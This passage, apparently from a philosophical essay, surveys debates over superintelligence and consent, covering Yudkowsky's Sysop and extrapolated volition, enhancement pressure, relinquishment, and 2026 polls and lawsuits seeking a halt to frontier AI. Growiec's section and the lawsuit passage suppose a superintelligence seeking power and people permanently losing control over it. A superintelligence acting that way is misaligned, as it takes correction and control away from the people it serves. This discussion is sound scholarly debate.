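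He also argued that the AI would predict Ana's own judgement rather than impose its makers' idea of a good life. It would provide emergency aid and a breathing space, and as people grew wiser, their direct votes would replace its predictions. If people's extrapolated wishes ruled out acting on extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and could veto it.

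These safeguards answer the charge that programmers would be forcing their values on everyone, but Ana has a different complaint. Unlike Fred, who can open box B and see the diamond, she can't see the woman she would become, and if the AI prevents the deletion, she never finds out whether she would have regretted it. The further the AI looks beyond what she would readily accept, the less she can correct it from her own experience. A year's delay is much easier to defend than a permanent refusal, because she can judge for herself when it ends.

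Coherent extrapolated volition poses another problem for liberty, because a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority. A reader named Christian Rovner raised this objection, and Yudkowsky admitted it. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might exclude the other 20% from the process, or let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. In 2001, the Sysop's main purpose had been to prevent such torture. Yudkowsky now refused to write a bill of rights into the first version, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He added that he had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure.

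He argued for starting with a collective decision on the grounds that humanity could later choose a system based on individual wishes, whereas a system that began with individuals could never rewrite the rules for how they interact. But humanity could make that later choice only if the majority stayed willing to change its mind, and the excluded 20% would have no way to rejoin the process. A few fixed protections might be partly wrong, but they would at least keep everyone in the process long enough to correct them.

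Hanson made a simpler objection in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He argued that an AI that serves the considered wishes of all humanity still serves a value that its makers chose, and that many people would regard building it as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. He is right that sharing fairly differs from stealing, but Hanson's objection still holds because the others may not have agreed to let that person divide the pie.

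### Games and purposes

If machines could take care of everything important, people would need some other reason to make an effort. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an influential answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid carrying it there, because those rules make golf possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which people can have anything by wishing for it. Someone who wants to build houses can build them by hand, and someone who wants to find scientific truths can refuse to look up the answers. Both are playing games, and Suits concluded that game-playing is what makes utopia worth living in.

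Chess supports Suits's view, because people play it with at least as much enthusiasm as they did before Deep Blue. But chess doesn't meet a practical need as surgery does, so it is weak evidence of how surgeons would feel if machines operated better. Suits also had doubts, and his book ends with a vision in which people in utopia decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only games. They begin persuading themselves that the houses they build and the discoveries they make are necessary after all.

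In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argues that machines would remove the practical need for many leisure activities as well as for jobs. People who exercise to stay fit could take a pill instead, and a machine could choose their clothes and furniture better than they could. He distinguishes artificial purposes, which people adopt or create to have something to do, from natural ones, which they have anyway. Games provide artificial purposes, and so does the Culture when it adjusts the amount of supervision to suit its citizens.

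Some natural purposes would survive even if machines could do everything, because they require a particular person to act. If your friend wants a song that *you* wrote, a better song by a machine won't do. People might also want to honour their ancestors or keep up a tradition themselves. These purposes answer Yudkowsky's worry better than Contact's good works do, since no Mind can take them over. But they depend on other people continuing to care who does things. If your friend came to prefer the machine's songs, you would lose that purpose, even though your friend meant no harm.

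The philosopher Harvey Lederman is less easily consoled in "ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life", a 2025 guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, where he describes recurring fits of dread at the thought that machines will soon do everyone's job. He considers the reply that people will find new sources of meaning, but he thinks that even a good future could lack something valuable that people now get from necessary work and from discovery. Later generations might not miss it, and if they live well without it, the loss may fall mostly on people who grew up with different hopes. But the fact that nobody misses something doesn't prove that it was worthless. The same difficulty arose with Peer, who was content to make thousands of table legs.

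The economist Jakub Growiec, in an essay from January 2026, worries more about control than about work. He argues that people generally try to maximise control over their surroundings, so humanity's coherent extrapolated volition almost certainly includes refusing to give it up. A superintelligence that ran the world might then create a bloodless dystopia. Yet he thinks the only good future *with* superintelligence is one in which it serves that volition, and he can't imagine a concrete way to get there.

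If Growiec is right about what people want, a superintelligence that served them faithfully would have to hand control back. Yudkowsky's 2004 design allows for this, as does his picture of a machine that fades into the background. Growiec doubts it would happen, because he expects any superintelligence to seek power whatever its goals. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how such a machine would behave. He disagrees with Suits and Bostrom about value. They think people could live well in a world they no longer need to run, while he thinks losing control is itself the harm.

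Growiec's premise seems too strong. People hand over control all the time, to pilots, surgeons and spouses, and often feel better for it. He also observes that civilisation already develops without central control, and that people who are cautious individually can be reckless as a species. Most people therefore have less control over humanity's direction to lose than he suggests. They have far more control over their own work, homes and friendships, and a superintelligence could leave much of that alone even while it ran everything else. But people can take back control from a pilot or a surgeon by choosing another one, and it is far from clear that they could do the same with a superintelligence.

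## Could a person refuse to take part?

Someone who doubts that people could take back control from a superintelligence may prefer to avoid the Singularity altogether. They could try to stop it beforehand or decline enhancement afterwards. Most transhumanists thought that people should be free to stay human, but few thought that objectors had a right to delay the Singularity.

### Places for people who stay human

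In 2001 Yudkowsky used the word "pedestrian" for a person who keeps to human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. He credited the term to someone who asked to be called Debbie the Roboteer. He explained that pedestrians are slow and get caught in the rain, but they have rights and nobody may run them over.

He thought Earth might become a refuge for pedestrians if people wanted one. Because the Sysop was to offer everyone an equal share of the Solar System, he judged it fair for pedestrians to keep Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth accounts for about 0.22% of the mass of the planets, which would require 13 million pedestrians out of the six billion people then alive. If the Sun is included, Earth's share is about one part in 333,000, and 18,000 pedestrians would be enough.

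People who stayed on Earth would still live under the Sysop, which Yudkowsky expected to keep an unobtrusive presence there, for example to stop residents from creating an AI they could torment. The pedestrians' children are a harder problem, because they didn't choose to live in a refuge. A guardian that respects volition would presumably have to offer them the alternative once they could understand it, and the community might lose many of its young people in every generation. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that forgoes cars and mains electricity, let their children decide as young adults whether to join the church, and most do. But the pedestrians' children would have a much stronger reason to leave, because they could gain thousands of years of life.

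Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) imagines the year 2099, when most people are software or have computers in their brains. The rest are "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs, whose rights are protected by "grandfather legislation". People without implants can't hold a meaningful conversation with people who have them, though enhanced artists make "MOSH art" that a MOSH could in theory appreciate. MOSHs therefore can't follow their society's debates, including any about repealing the law that protects them.

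Vinge described no such law. In the best Singularity he could imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who remain unaltered can hope for "benign treatment", perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". That appearance would protect nobody if the slaves stopped cooperating. Vinge feared that the enhanced would become a "sinister elite", but he took some comfort from the modern world, where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. This comfort doesn't extend to people who refuse enhancement, because they decline to copy the winners.

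### Morphological freedom

Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, gave a fuller defence of the right to refuse. Morphological freedom, a term Max More had used in the 1990s, is the right to change your body as you wish or to leave it alone. Sandberg derived it roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to live and to seek happiness.
2. They disagree about what makes a happy life, so they need the freedom to pursue it in their own ways.
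3. Anyone who can threaten your body can make you obey, so freedom requires a right to your own body.
4. Some people can't be healthy or happy without changing their bodies, so this right must include the right to change them.

Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that nobody may force you to change or stop you from changing, but nobody has to help you. Sandberg said that if he wanted green skin, that would be his own problem. He confined the argument to informed, consenting adults and set aside hard cases such as changes to a person's own motives. The New Atlantis objected that the idea pushes modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". This describes the argument fairly, but a critic would still have to show which step goes too far.

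To show how this freedom could be threatened, Sandberg describes a government official in a country with national health care. New treatments can restore function to many disabled people, and the official wants to save money by curing everyone. Many disabled people would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and identities around a disability and would feel a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Banning compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refuse as irresponsible and wasteful. That August, Sandberg told the extropians' list that some self-professed transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting a right to stay as they were.

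He thought the right to refuse would be safer if the same principle also protected the right to change. Laws based only on fear of a technology lose support as people get used to it, but people who want to use the technology will also defend a right that covers both choices. This is a good political argument, and it addresses pressure from officials well. It is less effective against pressure from competitors, who can apply it without violating any right.

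### When everyone else enhances

Suppose two equally good lawyers compete for a job worth 100 points to either of them. If both enhance or neither does, each has an even chance. If only one enhances, that one gets the job nine times out of ten. Enhancement costs 10 points in money and side effects. Your average result is then:

| | Your rival stays the same | Your rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay the same** | 50 | 10 |
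| **You enhance** | 80 | 40 |

Whatever the other lawyer does, you gain 30 points by enhancing. The other lawyer reasons the same way, so you both enhance and get 40 points each, instead of the 50 you would each have got if neither had enhanced. Nobody forced either of you, and you both had full morphological freedom throughout.

In reply to such worries, Sandberg argued that a society that values diversity will always contain people who refuse to follow the crowd, and others who admire them for it. That admiration might make up for some lost jobs, but probably not all of them. Sandberg also expected prices to fall so fast that enhancement would not divide people into lasting classes. Falling prices would help people who want enhancement and can't afford it, but they would increase the pressure on everyone else. If the cost in the example falls from 10 points to 1, each lawyer gains 39 points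 instead of 30 by enhancing.

The example assumes that enhancement only helps people to outdo one another. Suppose instead that it also lets each lawyer do useful extra work worth 30 points to them. If both enhance, each now gets 70 points, so most people would welcome it. Someone who refuses on principle still falls from 50 points to 10, but the enhanced rival rises from 50 to 110 and could give the refuser 40 points while still coming out ahead. In the original case the rival gains only 30 points, which is too little to make up for the refuser's loss of 40. So a society can compensate refusers if enhancement makes people more productive, and has a reason to discourage enhancement if it doesn't.

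James Hughes gave a democratic answer in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted the state to make sure that enhancements are safe, provide them to everyone, and guarantee a basic income and equal citizenship to all, enhanced or not. A democracy could also tax or forbid enhancements that only help people win contests, much as sports bodies ban doping. But free enhancement adds to the pressure on those who don't want it, and refusers could end up as a small minority who depend on the votes of people much cleverer than they are.

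Libertarians reply that nobody is entitled to be able to compete successfully. A typist who refused to learn to use a computer, for example, had no claim on those who did. The science writer Ronald Bailey, who made the libertarian case in *Liberation Biology* (2005), wanted individuals rather than majorities to make these decisions. A majority that can subsidise enhancement can also ban it or make it compulsory. People who refuse enhancement can still trade with one another, invest in the enhanced economy and set up their own communities.

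The Amish show that this can work, since there are now about 400,000 of them and the number is growing quickly. But they rely on exemptions from American law, including one that lets them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They also sell food and furniture to neighbours who are no more intelligent than they are. A community of pedestrians might have nothing to sell that its neighbours couldn't make better, and would have to buy land at prices the neighbours set. The libertarian answer is therefore much more convincing if refusers start with secure property, such as the equal share that Yudkowsky proposed.

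Neither answer helps much when countries compete. A state that discourages enhancement may fall behind one that encourages it, and no higher authority can tax the winner. If pressure between countries would eventually make refusal worthless, an objector's best chance may be to stop the technology before anyone has it.

### Who may start it?

Vinge expected rivalry to keep progress going even if every government was in "deadly fear" of the result. On this view, asking for the public's consent is pointless. But even if someone is bound to build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that any particular person may build it. A bank robber can't excuse himself by saying that another gang was planning the same robbery. He would have a better excuse if the other gang meant to shoot the staff, and most defences of building superintelligence first similarly argue that someone else would do more harm.

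Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, set out beliefs for people who work to bring the Singularity about. Four of them bear on the question of consent:

- Globalism requires Singularitarians to share whatever fate they expect for the rest of humanity. They may believe that the Singularity will exterminate everyone, provided they believe it will exterminate them too.
- Solidarity rejects delay. Sooner or later somebody will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and only the superintelligence can have a conscience. Meanwhile 150,000 people die every day.
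- Independence makes the Singularity a personal goal. A Singularitarian needs no permission from other Singularitarians, and would carry on alone if all the others died.
- Nonsuppression opposes bans on any advanced technology, even nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to cause a short and planetwide war.

A person can share other people's fate without having their consent. A bus driver who takes a dangerous mountain road shares the passengers' fate, but they may still object to the route. Yudkowsky's case against bans also counts against his own project. He wrote that human beings can't trust themselves to navigate the future without ethical safeguards, and that he could not presume to know better than the people developing technologies he thought dangerous. Someone that unsure of his own judgment should also hesitate to start an irreversible change for everyone.

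In October 2001, a member of the extropians' list was promoting political strategies for transhumanists. Yudkowsky replied that these strategies needed far too many people. He wrote that mass movements such as the American Revolution and Martin Luther King's campaign have succeeded, but that they need enormous sums of money, a core of activists who devote their lives to the cause, and about a generation to prepare. A research project needs money and talented people, but not a majority of a country's population. He suggested that readers imagine all their work had to be finished by 2008 to do any good.

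As advice on tactics, this was sound. Small groups of researchers built the systems that led to today's AI, and no electorate voted on them first. But the ease of acting without a majority also makes such projects dangerous. Suppose twenty laboratories could each launch an unsafe superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one launches is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a majority had to agree, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg later called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It implies that a careful person should treat most others' reluctance to launch as evidence that launching is unsafe.

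### Giving up dangerous technologies

The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are in some respects more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they can produce things that copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check compliance, and scientists would swear not to work on weapons of mass destruction. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for its rivals.

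The environmental writer Bill McKibben reached a similar conclusion about parents in *Enough* (2003). If some parents engineer cleverer children, others will feel they must do the same, as with the two lawyers. The child can't refuse at all, and may never know whether its achievements are its own. McKibben therefore wanted societies to refuse together while they still could. One of his examples was Japan, which largely gave up guns in the seventeenth century.

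In his 2001 reply to Joy, Yudkowsky focused on the word "we". He argued that a humanity united enough to relinquish AI could more easily end world hunger, and he asked anyone who disagreed to start by relinquishing nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also argued that if the democracies banned AI, improving computers would still bring it within reach of hostile states, then small factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He preferred what he called selective support, in which people choose the technology they want to come first and help speed it up. This does some good however few people join in, whereas a ban works only with enough political power behind it.

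Max More objected that relinquishment would also mean giving up cures for disease and ageing, and that enforcing it would require something close to a police state. Kurzweil accepted narrow forms of it, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but thought a broad ban would drive research underground.

Historical examples support both sides. The treaty against biological weapons has kept most countries from developing them for fifty years, yet the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. Japan got by with few guns for over two centuries while it was isolated, but had to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853. A society can evidently refuse a technology for a long time if it can keep rivals away or inspect them.

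Yudkowsky also warned that people who panic at one danger may run into a larger one. He imagined a choice between accepting a 20% risk of catastrophe and trying to avoid all risk, with a 5% chance of success and a 90% risk of catastrophe if the attempt fails. The second option carries an 85.5% risk (0.95 × 0.9). On those figures, a ban would be safer only if it had at least a 78% chance of working. If going ahead carried an 80% risk instead, a ban would need only an 11% chance. This explains much of why Yudkowsky, who called relinquishment impossible in 2001, came to campaign for a treaty, since he now thinks disaster is almost certain without one.

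A ban also looks more practical than it did in 2001. Training the most capable systems still takes huge data centres and specialised chips from a few manufacturers, which inspectors could find far more easily than a computer in a basement. But the cost of matching any given system keeps falling, so a treaty that worked at first would have to become stricter over time.

### The public's answer

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to stay in force until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Even a superintelligence that every expert trusted would therefore need the public's agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists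 call for a prohibition* says companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

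The opposition has since spread well beyond AI researchers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists trade unions, teachers, actors and Christian groups among its endorsers. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats both conditions and condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, almost certainly a reference to transhumanists. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that popular video creators are promoting, asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. After world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for reining in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions.

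Polls by independent organisations are consistent with this. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults held that view in late September, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten people in the September poll also thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

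These results make it hard to claim that the American public has agreed to the present pace of AI development. They don't show that it wants a permanent ban, since people can want development to slow down without wanting it to stop. The questions were also about AI in general, not superintelligence. Only about 4% of humanity lives in the United States, but a superintelligence built there would affect everyone.

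Some opponents have gone to court instead of waiting for legislators. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Their complaint answers Vinge almost directly, objecting that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The groups also warn of a permanent loss of control and cite the companies' leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups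 sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Several states are also suing OpenAI. In September Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Such an order would come close to a legal ban on Good's intelligence explosion, at least for one company. But an American court can't bind a laboratory in China, so Yudkowsky's old objection about countries that don't comply still applies. A judge who halted development would also be applying existing law to particular companies, which is different from finding out what the public wants.

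### How much agreement would be enough?

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define "strong public buy-in". Unanimity is too much to ask, because one person could then veto a cure for ageing that billions want. A bare majority seems too little for a change that could kill the minority and that no later vote could reverse. Many countries require more than a simple majority to amend their constitutions, even though amendments can be repealed. The riskier a change is and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the case for wide agreement across many countries, not just the one where the superintelligence is built.

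A refusal also affects people who don't share it. At Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, and some of them would gladly have accepted the risk. Ending the pause later would not help those who had died. Supporters of a pause can answer that failing to rescue someone is different from putting them in danger.

Objectors would be easier to persuade before the Singularity if they had a reliable way to stay human after it, because they would have less to lose. Yudkowsky's refuge on Earth might satisfy many of them if they could be sure of getting it. But the refuge would depend on the superintelligence keeping its makers' promise, so it could reassure only people who already trust the superintelligence.
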